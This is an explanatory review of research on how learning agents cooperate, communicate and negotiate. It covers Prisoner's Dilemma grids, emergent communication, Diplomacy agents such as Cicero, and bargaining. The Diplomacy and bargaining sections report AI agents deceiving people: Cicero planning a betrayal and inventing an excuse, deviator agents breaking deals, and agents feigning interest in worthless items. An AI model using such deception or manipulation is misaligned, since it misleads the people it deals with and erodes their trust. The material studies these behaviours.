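In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) studied 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Each agent repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours and could see its own and their moves from the previous round. The agents all used the same deep Q-network and trained it on their pooled experience, a common way to save computation.

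In Weng and Lee's game, mutual cooperation earned each agent 1 and mutual defection earned each 0. An agent that defected against a cooperator earned 1 + D and the cooperator earned −D, with D between 0.10 and 0.40. The higher the "temperature", the more often agents explored by choosing the action they valued less. Weng and Lee lowered the temperature gradually over 95,000 training steps, then switched off learning and measured cooperation for another 5,000 steps at a fixed temperature of 0.10. They ran each setting with 30 random seeds.

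Cooperation declined steadily as either D or the amount of exploration in training increased. With D at 0.25, it remained fairly high when the average temperature over the first half of training was at most 0.2, and dropped sharply above that. The network's estimates for cooperating and defecting also grew closer until they were almost equal. Larger grids of 1,600 and 2,500 agents gave similar results, as did changes to the network's size, memory and discount factor.

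Weng and Lee attribute the decline in cooperation to the shared network, which has to learn from many agents whose neighbours are all changing at once. Giving the network both the current temperature and the training progress as inputs removed the decline. Splitting the agents into ten random groups, each with its own network, made cooperation less sensitive to heavy exploration.

But the split also made cooperation much rarer. Weng and Lee set the cut-off for a "collapse" of cooperation at 55% for the single network and only 15% for the ten. Sharing a policy may therefore make cooperation more sensitive to exploration but also easier to reach. This would fit Bertrand and colleagues' proof, in which two agents with a shared Q-table switch to cooperation at the same moment.

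Heavy exploration in training led to less cooperation afterwards in this experiment, but the agents did not start out cooperating, so it did not test whether exploration destroys existing cooperation. The agents also still chose partly at random when their cooperation was measured. At a temperature of 0.10, an agent that values cooperating 0.1 points above defecting still defects 27% of the time. Weng and Lee report a further test in which agents always took the action they valued more, but they give its temperature as 1, which in their formula would make choices more random.

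Other evidence on exploration is mixed. Heavy exploration kept Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners from cooperating, but Meylahn and Schäfer's mostly cooperated despite constant exploration. In evolving populations, mutation plays a similar role by introducing new strategies, and *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that it can increase cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin's populations recovered from small shocks when learning rates varied. Exploration does most harm when agents respond badly to an unexpected defection, or when their cooperation is a convention that works only in sequences of moves the agents are used to.

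### Does constant re-planning undermine cooperation?

Agents might also abandon cooperation because they keep recalculating whether it is worthwhile. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, tested this in a grid-world Stag Hunt. An agent could catch a hare alone for a reward of 1, but catching a stag required several agents at the same spot.

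At every step, their "rational" agents watched how the others moved, estimated which animal each was chasing, simulated 15 possible futures and chose the most rewarding target. "Willed" agents kept pursuing the same target. Neither kind learned from one game to the next, so the experiment concerns planning rather than reinforcement learning.

In the most relevant test, a stag required four hunters, and Huang and colleagues compared agents that re-planned at every step with agents that planned once at the start and kept to their choice. They averaged the group's payoff, scaled to a standard range, over 300 games:

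| Reward per hunter for a stag | Re-planned at every step | Planned once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.510 |
| 50 | 0.716 | 0.782 |

Commitment helped when the stag was worth 50 hares to each hunter, but hurt when it was worth 10. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents that keep re-planning react to chance movements and give up on a joint hunt too early, while a committed agent is easier for others to predict. With the smaller reward, the harm from sticking to a wrong target evidently outweighed these benefits.

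The number of hunters required also mattered. When Huang and colleagues mixed rational agents with agents committed to hunting stags, the committed agents lowered the group's payoff if two hunters were enough. If five or six were needed, every additional committed agent raised it. If seven or more were needed, committed agents made no difference until they reached a critical mass.

A Stag Hunt has fear but no greed, so nobody gains by exploiting a committed partner. In Huang and colleagues' mathematical analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the rational agents defect and exploit the committed cooperators. Even in the Stag Hunt, when a search procedure chose the mix of agents that was best for the group, the most committed members earned less than the least committed ones at most levels of difficulty. Agents that learn from their own rewards would therefore tend to lose the commitment that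 their group depends on.

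## Does a channel for messages make cooperation easier to learn?

Cooperation is hard to learn partly because agents have to switch to it together. Separate learners might coordinate the switch by telling each other what they are about to do. But agents that start without a language have to learn one first, and they may also learn to lie.

In research on emergent communication, agents get a channel for symbols that start with no meaning. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes the simplest case, a signalling game that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. A sender sees an object and sends a message, and a receiver tries to pick that object out of several. Both earn a reward if the receiver picks correctly. The code they have settled on by the end of training is their emergent language.

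Such messages are a form of cheap talk. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) lists three properties: sending a message does not reduce the sender's reward, the message does not commit the sender to anything, and the sender can lie.

### The joint exploration problem

Game theorists call it a babbling equilibrium when a speaker sends meaningless messages and the listener ignores them. Neither agent gains by changing alone, because the speaker gains nothing from meaningful messages that are ignored, and the listener has nothing to learn from meaningless ones. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the counterpart in reinforcement learning as a channel that the agents ignore.

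Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why slight use of the channel often gives the other agent nothing useful to learn. Suppose that turning left is correct 60% of the time, and that the speaker's messages are only slightly informative, so left is correct 55% of the time after one symbol and 65% after another. The listener should still always turn left, so the messages change nothing and the speaker gets no more reward for making them slightly clearer. Many training methods also reward some randomness to keep agents exploring, which pushes messages back towards noise.

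Eccles and colleagues tested two training aids. One rewards the speaker for using many different symbols overall but choosing fairly predictably in each situation. The other rewards the listener for acting differently when it receives a message than it would without one. Neither aid specifies what a symbol should mean. Each gets one agent to start using the channel, which gives the other agent something to learn from.

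In both test games the agents shared a single reward, so they had no reason to lie. In the first, each agent saw a handwritten digit, and the listener had to name the sum. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent could see treasure but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs in which the agents did clearly better than agents could without messages:

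| Training aid | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The aids did not always lead to a good code. In a typical successful run of Treasure Hunt, the speaker reported on only one of the four tunnels.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, show that the deadlock disappears if only the sender has to learn. Their sender is a Q-learner that observes a number between 0 and 1, and both players want the receiver's action to match it. The receiver always knows the sender's current habits and makes the best reply. If the sender happens to use one symbol slightly more often for high numbers, the receiver responds to that symbol with a slightly higher action. The sender then earns more by using the symbol for high numbers, so the association grows. All 1,000 simulations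 that began with babbling achieved at least 98% of the gain from perfect communication.

This receiver has no habits to unlearn. It can also adjust its action by any small amount, whereas the listener in the left-or-right example had to ignore weak signals. Two independent learners with a few distinct actions have neither advantage.

### When interests conflict

A sender whose interests differ from the receiver's has a reason to mislead. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much the two can still communicate. In their model, the sender knows a number x between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to x, but the sender wants it to be x + b, where b is the sender's bias. Exact reports can't be stable, because if the receiver believed them, the sender would add b to every report, and the receiver would then stop believing them.

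Vaguer messages can be stable. Suppose b is 0.1 and the sender reports only whether x is below or above 0.3. The receiver's best replies are the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. When x is exactly 0.3, the sender wants an action of 0.4, so it is indifferent between these two equally distant replies. It prefers 0.15 when x is lower and 0.65 when x is higher, so it never gains by lying. No finer division is stable at this bias, and once b reaches one quarter, the only stable outcome is babbling, in which messages carry no information. In theory, then, messages become less informative as interests diverge, and communication stops before those interests are completely opposed.

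Early experiments with learning agents seemed more discouraging. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own hidden value for each kind of item. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The limit varied between 4 and 10 turns, because with a known limit one agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

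The agents had up to two channels. One showed each proposal to the other agent and bound the proposer to it. The other carried strings of arbitrary symbols, which were cheap talk. When the proposal channel was closed, proposals still determined the division, but the agent accepting one could not see it. Selfish agents trained on their own rewards, and prosocial agents on the sum of both. The table gives their joint reward as a share of the maximum, averaged over 20 training runs:

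| Agents | No channel | Cheap talk only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Cheap talk, using symbols with no preset meaning, did not help the selfish agents. They sent the same symbol over and over and asked for everything on every turn, and which agent got it varied at random. They did compromise when they could see each other's proposals, but the meaning of a proposal was built into the game, so they had no code to learn.

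Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the agents' hidden values from their messages. For the two selfish agents, it was right 21% and 25% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. For the prosocial pair, it was right 26% of the time for one agent and 81% for the other, because the first had become the listener and the second the speaker. Cao and colleagues suspect that selfish agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish each other for lying.

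*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) showed that the failure was not general, because standard learning algorithms did produce communication between partly competing agents. In its sender-receiver game, each agent had a point on a circle that it wanted the receiver to choose. The angle between the two points set the degree of conflict, from 0° for identical interests to 180° for opposite ones. Communication declined as the angle grew and became negligible from about 120°.

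Noukhovitch and colleagues also re-ran the negotiation game. One agent gained an advantage and learned to hide its proposals, since it had nothing to gain by revealing them. When the researchers changed the rule for ending the game, selfish agents did communicate. The original failure to communicate was therefore partly due to the rules of that game, under which only one side stood to benefit from messages.

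Two studies have since put learning agents into Crawford and Sobel's game. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) found that when both sender and receiver learned, the agents came close to the most informative behaviour the theory allows, and that their messages became less informative as bias rose.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen prove that a biased Q-learning sender never settles on any equilibrium when the receiver always makes the best reply. In their simulations, the sender used a single message for the highest numbers. For lower numbers, it kept exaggerating by sending the message for a slightly higher number until the receiver adjusted, then moved on to another message. The meanings of the messages kept changing, yet both players earned more than in the best stable equilibrium. This result depends on the receiver keeping up with every change, and the economists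 expect messages to be less informative if it lags behind.

### Rewards for influence

Another way to get agents talking is to reward a speaker when its messages change what others do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured influence by comparing a listener's action probabilities after the actual message with its average probabilities over the messages that the speaker could have sent:

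influence = Σ p(action | message) × ln[p(action | message) / p(action)]

Suppose a listener can either clean or collect apples. If it cleans with probability 0.9 after a certain message but 0.5 on average, the influence is about 0.37. If it ignores messages, the influence is zero.

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five in Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent had one policy for acting, which it trained on the game's own rewards, and another for sending messages, which also earned the influence reward. The incentive to exploit others was therefore unchanged, and listeners were free to ignore messages that did not help them. Agents with a channel but no influence reward barely responded to one another's messages. In other versions agents had no channel and earned the reward by influencing others through their actions. These are the group's total rewards:

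| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No channel, game reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through actions, using learned predictions of others | 392 | 588 |

The influence reward roughly doubled the agents' total reward when they sent messages, but agents with no channel got the best result in each game. In one Cleanup run, an agent learned to move only when pursuing an apple, so the others could tell from its movements where apples were. Jaques and colleagues interpret a higher total as more cooperation, but agents that share information about apples may be better coordinated and still just as tempted to leave the cleaning to others.

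The influence reward is also less general than these figures suggest. Eccles and colleagues found no significant benefit from it in either of their games, and in the digit game it succeeded in none of 50 runs. They point out that a speaker can maximise its influence with messages unrelated to what it has seen.

Influence can also be harmful. Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish communication from manipulation, in which the sender steers the receiver at the receiver's expense. Jaques and colleagues argue that listeners would learn to ignore a speaker that misled them. In their experiments, agents who were more open to influence earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, but they warn that this may hold only when the same agents meet repeatedly. Eccles and colleagues also worry that their own aids could make agents easier to exploit in mixed-motive games.

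Researchers can also mistake meaningless messages for communication. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found agents whose messages predicted their own next actions but had no effect on anyone else. A better test is to change the message and see whether the listener behaves differently. When Eccles and colleagues replaced the speaker's messages in a typical Treasure Hunt run with the symbol for one tunnel, the listener reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101.

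### When the messages already have meaning

Agents that share a language from the start don't have to learn what messages mean, so experiments with them isolate the effect of incentives. Suppose a player promises to cooperate and its partner believes the promise. With the Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier, the player earns 4 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the player earns 3 by keeping the promise and 4 by breaking it, so the partner has no reason to believe the promise.

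Language models behave much as this predicts. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four different models play a Stag Hunt. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% when each model could send a single word before choosing.

They also tried messages in a repeated public-goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot that the experimenters multiply, and can pay to punish one another:

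| Multiplier | Messages | Contribution rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With the lower multiplier, messages increased contributions but made the group poorer. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that models which signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. The success with the higher multiplier is weaker evidence than it looks, because if four players share the pot equally, as is usual, players get back one token for each token they contribute. They lose nothing by contributing, so the game is no longer a social dilemma.

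Messages can leave agents open to exploitation even after training. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained with a learning-aware method mostly resisted defectors in Trust-and-Split, a dilemma that requires agents to communicate, but still earned less than the defectors (26.2 versus 30.0).

Who meets whom also affects whether promises are useful. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) models players who announce their intentions before a donation game. Some always promise to cooperate but cooperate only if their partner makes the same promise, so anyone who promises and then defects can exploit them. In this model, the announcements support cooperation when players interact only with their neighbours on a network. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) finds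 that announcements still support cooperation when players sometimes choose at random. Promises have a fixed meaning in both models.

For agents that learn from scratch, a channel is most useful when both sides gain from accurate messages and something in the training gets them started on a shared code. In a Prisoner's Dilemma without memory, the agents would have to learn a code that they have no reason to use honestly. Repeated play could give them a reason, because partners can punish a liar, but this would require the same kind of reciprocity that pairs of learners often fail to acquire. None of these experiments tests whether a learned code would help two independent learners switch to reciprocity at the same moment.

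## What do agents trained to play Diplomacy and to bargain show?

Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate before every move, help one another when it suits them, and can break their promises. People have played many thousands of games online, so researchers can compare agents that learned only from reward with agents that also learned from human play.

### Alliances in a game with one winner

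In Diplomacy, seven players start with three or four units each and compete for 34 supply centres. A player wins by holding 18. On each turn, the players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. An attacker needs support to overcome a defender, so players need allies to make progress. In the full game, they negotiate in private before writing orders, but their agreements aren't binding. In "no-press" Diplomacy, they can't send messages and can signal only through their orders.

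If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule gives each player the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Suppose two allies hold 12 centres each and the other five players hold 2 each. Each ally scores 47%, far more than the equal share of about 14%. If one ally then takes five centres from the other, it scores 81% and its former partner scores 14%.

Allies in Diplomacy face a temptation much like the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the whole game is not a social dilemma. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the players can't all do better by cooperating, and an alliance can gain only if someone outside it loses. Diplomacy tests whether an agent can find partners, coordinate with them, and judge when a partnership no longer benefits it. Betraying an ally at the right moment is good play, so an agent that does this hasn't failed to learn.

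### Self-play without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. On each turn, one neural network proposed promising orders for every player, and another estimated how good the resulting positions would be. DORA searched for an approximate equilibrium among these orders and played it. Both networks then learned from the outcome.

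In a two-player version of the game, where nobody has an ally, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, its success depended on the company it kept. Bakhtin and colleagues compared it with SearchBot, an earlier agent built from human games, and with an agent that started from human play and then improved by self-play. An equal share would be 14.3%:

| One player | Six co-players | The one player's score |
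|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |

Lack of skill can't explain the last row, because the two DORAs differed only in the random seed of their training. Bakhtin and colleagues point to support orders, which are useless unless they match the attack exactly, so two allies attacking a third player have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports. Either arrangement works if everyone expects it, so separate training runs can settle on different ones. The Q-learning sellers that lost most of their high prices with new partners had a similar problem.

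### Anchoring agents to human play

An agent that has to work with people needs to share their conventions. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a method called piKL, which rewards an agent for doing well but charges it for departing from human habits. The agent chooses its policy π to maximise

expected reward − λ × KL(π‖τ)

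Here τ is the "anchor", a model trained to predict human moves. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies give every move the same probability and grows as they differ more. The number λ sets how heavily a policy is penalized for differing from the anchor.

If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to τ × e^(Q/λ), where Q is the move's expected reward. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B's expected reward is 0.02 higher. With λ at 0.1, the agent plays B 12% of the time. With λ at 0.01 it plays B 45% of the time, and with λ at 0.001 almost always. A small λ lets the agent abandon human habits that lower its expected reward, but it still follows the anchor when moves have nearly equal value, as when it chooses between equally good conventions.

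Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built this objective into self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. Diplodocus models the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, some close to the human model and others more calculating. It uses a low λ for most of its own moves. The anchor stays the same throughout training. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) also uses a fixed anchor, to keep an agent from drifting away from human conventions.

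Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, placing one agent among six humans in each game. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, ranking first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. That is about an equal one-seventh share of the score, so DORA was roughly an average player among people, although it had beaten experts in the two-player version. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. But when three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

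Diplodocus went beyond copying people. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects professional players' views, the agent repeatedly found strategies that experienced players usually avoid, such as playing Germany mainly as a naval power. One professional still won't use its full German opening because it means "going all in" on one alliance.

### How Cicero linked words to plans

Diplodocus could not talk. Later in 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented Cicero, which negotiates in English. Cicero combines a planning module with a language model, and connects them through "intents", the moves it has in mind for itself and for the player it is addressing. It works in four steps:

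1. The planning module uses piKL to predict what every other player will do. The anchor takes account of the conversation so far, so a promise of support makes support a likelier prediction.
2. Cicero chooses the move that does best against those predictions. For its partner, it considers the moves that the partner would plausibly make and picks the one most useful to Cicero.
3. The language model writes a message that fits both moves.
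4. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score.

Cicero repeats the process whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan.

The language model learned to write by imitating nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 human games. To teach it how words relate to moves, the researchers labelled each message with the moves that its sender and recipient would probably make if the conversation ended there. The model that produced these labels was trained only on situations in which the players did not seem to be lying. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the planning module, but not the language model, in self-play games without conversations.

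Cicero played 40 anonymous games against 82 people in an online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. No message during the games suggested that anyone had recognised it as a machine.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of its creators, went further, saying it was designed to "never intentionally backstab" (quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*). Andrew Goff, a professional player who worked on the project, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie.

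Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute this description. They found several broken promises in Cicero's games. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before it made the promise. In another exchange, Cicero explained a ten-minute outage by claiming to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

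The two sides judge deception by different standards. Cicero's makers check whether each message matched Cicero's plan when it was sent. Cicero replanned after every message, so it could send a promise that matched its plan and drop that plan minutes later. Park and colleagues count behaviour as deceptive if it systematically creates false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than truth, whatever the system had planned. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also judges Cicero by what it led other players to accept. It classes Cicero as deceptive while acknowledging that its makers engineered it for honesty.

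Cicero sometimes failed by its makers' standard too. Experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, and the filter for contradictions caught only 65% of them in a test. Another filter blocked messages expected to lower Cicero's reward, including some that would have revealed an attack. So although the language model was not trained on reward, estimates of reward helped decide which messages it could send.

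### How much did Cicero cooperate and persuade?

Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero misled people but not how often. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, who knew that some opponents were machines, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Before each round of negotiation, the players recorded the moves they were planning. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a player as persuaded if it made a move that another player had suggested and that it had not originally planned. They counted a commitment as broken if a player said it would make a move and then did not.

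| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did, and was about half as persuasive with them. The first comparison is uncertain because the software used to detect broken commitments was right about only half of the cases it flagged. The software also checked individual moves, so it could miss the betrayal of a general alliance.

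People trusted Cicero less than its record justified. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of its messages, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also marked about 5% of their own messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold a grudge. That belief was reasonable, since Cicero's makers note that it didn't model how its messages would affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

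Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it filled 59% of the player slots, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. Its messages seem to have contributed little. In a further 180 games among copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let three of the seven players send messages. The best form of communication added 0.2 supply centres, which was within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying".

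### What happens when agents can break agreements

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, found much larger benefits from negotiation among agents that made explicit deals instead of chatting. They started with no-press agents that had been trained first to imitate people and then by reinforcement learning. They then stopped training the agents' networks and added negotiation by hand.

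The agents negotiated using one of two procedures. In the simpler one, two players could agree to a peace that barred each from attacking the other's units or entering its supply centres during the coming turn. In the other, each player could propose to each other player an exact move for the two of them, and a deal took effect if both chose it. The agents simulated the next turn with and without each possible deal and looked for deals that gave both sides a balanced gain.

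At first the agents could not break their deals. With peace deals, negotiators won up to 56% more often than agents that could not negotiate. With exact joint moves, they won up to 2.49 times as often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators at the table. (A later section covers enforceable contracts.)

Kramár and colleagues then allowed agents to break agreements, as the rules of Diplomacy do. A "conditional deviator" accepted a deal, assumed its partner would keep it, and chose whichever move then looked best. Against agents that always kept their word, these deviators won two to three times as often as their opponents.

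The researchers tried two defences. One kind of agent refused all further deals with a player that had broken one. This reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. "Sanctioning" agents went further and chose moves to maximise

own chance of winning − α × the deviator's chance of winning

with α set to 1. Suppose one move gives a sanctioning agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 25%, while another gives them 17% and 15%. An ordinary agent prefers the first, but the sanctioning agent takes the second, giving up 3 percentage points to cost the deviator 10. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than they did.

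Kramár and colleagues also built a deviator that kept every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned the thresholds for these two conditions so that it would win as often as possible against six sanctioning agents. The best version honoured 99.8% of its peace deals and 99.7% of its agreements on joint moves. With peace deals, it first broke one on average at turn 82 of games that lasted 101 turns, and it won 53% of the games in which it broke a deal. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents with peace deals, and 1.0% more often with joint moves.

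The timing resembles last-round defection in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end. People also play Diplomacy this way, often keeping promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

Sanctioning made honesty advantageous, but the agents did not learn to sanction. Kramár and colleagues programmed them to do it, and used reward to tune only the two thresholds. The arrangement is also not fully stable, because punishing others puts the punisher at a disadvantage, so an agent free to learn might stop doing it, and late betrayal still brings a small gain. These experiments provide evidence about how agents can maintain cooperation, but little about how they might discover it.

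### Bargaining and feigned interest

Bargaining is simpler than Diplomacy because both sides can gain from a deal. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had agents and people divide five to seven books, hats and balls by chatting in English. Each side had its own hidden values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The agents began by imitating 5,808 human conversations, whereas Cao and colleagues' agents, described earlier, played a related game with symbols that had no meaning at first.

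The researchers then tried to make the agents bargain better in two ways. One was reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the imitation agent. When they let both agents learn, the language stopped resembling English. The other was look-ahead, in which an agent thought of ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation several times for each, and sent the one with the best expected result. The table gives average scores, counting failed negotiations as zero:

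| Agent | Score with the imitation agent (own, partner's) | Deals reached | Score with people (own, partner's) | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4, 5.5 | 88% | 4.7, 5.8 | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1, 4.2 | 90% | 4.3, 5.0 | 67% |
| Look-ahead | 7.3, 5.1 | 93% | 5.2, 5.4 | 72% |
| Both | 8.3, 4.2 | 94% | 4.6, 4.2 | 57% |

Agents with both kinds of help had learned, by pursuing reward, to exploit a partner that never punished greed. They did very well against the imitation agent, which gave in when they kept repeating a demand. People often walked away, even though that earned them nothing. Against people, the agents scored slightly less than if they had only imitated people, and the two sides' combined score fell from 10.5 to 8.8.

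Lewis and colleagues also found many cases of an agent showing interest in an item that was worthless to it, then "conceding" the item later. In one conversation, an agent that valued only the hats began by demanding everything except the ball. When the human refused, the agent offered to take just the hats, and it got the full 10 points while the human got 6. The researchers conclude that the agents learned to deceive simply by pursuing their goals, since the human conversations were generally honest. But they don't report how often imitation agents did the same thing, and an agent that merely opened with a greedy demand and then retreated would behave in much the same way.

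### Language models as players

More recently, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a system that lets any general-purpose language model play the full game. In its benchmark, the model under test plays France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small, in 20 games with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Without messages, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points higher than Kimi-K2. With messages, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers link o3's stronger showing without messages to its having no negotiated obligations. With so few games and six identical, weak opponents, the result only hints that talking restrained o3.

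Final scores also don't show how models negotiate. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that much of the research on language models has focused on who wins and neglected the conversations. It adds that changing the prompt can turn a model from a cooperative negotiator into an adversarial one without retraining. A model's behaviour in such a game may therefore reflect its instructions as much as anything it has learned.

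### Learned from reward or copied from people?

The clearest evidence comes from a comparison in the Diplodocus experiments. Bakhtin and colleagues gave several agents the same network architecture but different mixtures of human data and reward, and had them play in a varied population of agents:

| Agent | Use of human games | Use of reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | Self-play | 13% |
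| HedgeBot | Source of its moves and values | Search during play only | 14% |
| DNVI | Starting point for self-play | Self-play | 15% |
| BRBot | Model for its training partners | Learning to beat those partners | 18% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point and source of candidate moves in training | Self-play | 20% |
| Diplodocus | Permanent anchor | Self-play | 28–29% |

Agents did best when they combined self-play with human data and the human model kept influencing them throughout. Neither self-play nor human data was enough alone. Starting from a human model added little if the agent could then drift away from it, and DNVI's moves did become less like human play as training went on.

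These agents learned the conventions that make an alliance workable mostly from people, and Cicero learned its language the same way. They learned from reward which alliances to pursue and when to leave them. Reward also produced some cooperative play that people had not shown them, such as Diplodocus's unusual commitment to an ally when it played Germany.

DORA is the only one of these agents that had to discover cooperation from scratch, and it is hard to tell how far it succeeded. Other agents did very badly when they played among copies of DORA, which suggests that the copies coordinated well with one another. But the scores in Diplomacy always add up to the same total, so cooperation can't raise the group's total reward as it does in Harvest and Cleanup. Researchers would have to measure it by counting how often DORA's copies supported one another's units.

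## Do agents that cooperate in training cooperate with strangers?

Agents that cooperate with their training partners often fail to cooperate with anyone else. For example, the pricing agents lost most of their high prices when researchers re-matched them with new partners. Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, checks for this failure across many games. Its results show that an agent can score well with strangers without being cooperative.

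### How Melting Pot tests agents

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built each test, called a scenario, by combining a game (the "substrate") with a set of ready-made bots that fill some of the player slots (the "background population"). The agents being tested (the "focal population") can practise the game without limit, but they never meet the bots before the test and don't learn during it. The first version had 21 games and about 85 scenarios.

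In "resident" scenarios, the focal agents outnumber the bots, which tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers join. In "visitor" scenarios, the bots are the majority, and the focal agents have to fit in with them. A third kind has no bots and fills every place with copies of a single focal agent, to test what happens if everyone behaves as it does. The score is the average reward of the focal players only.

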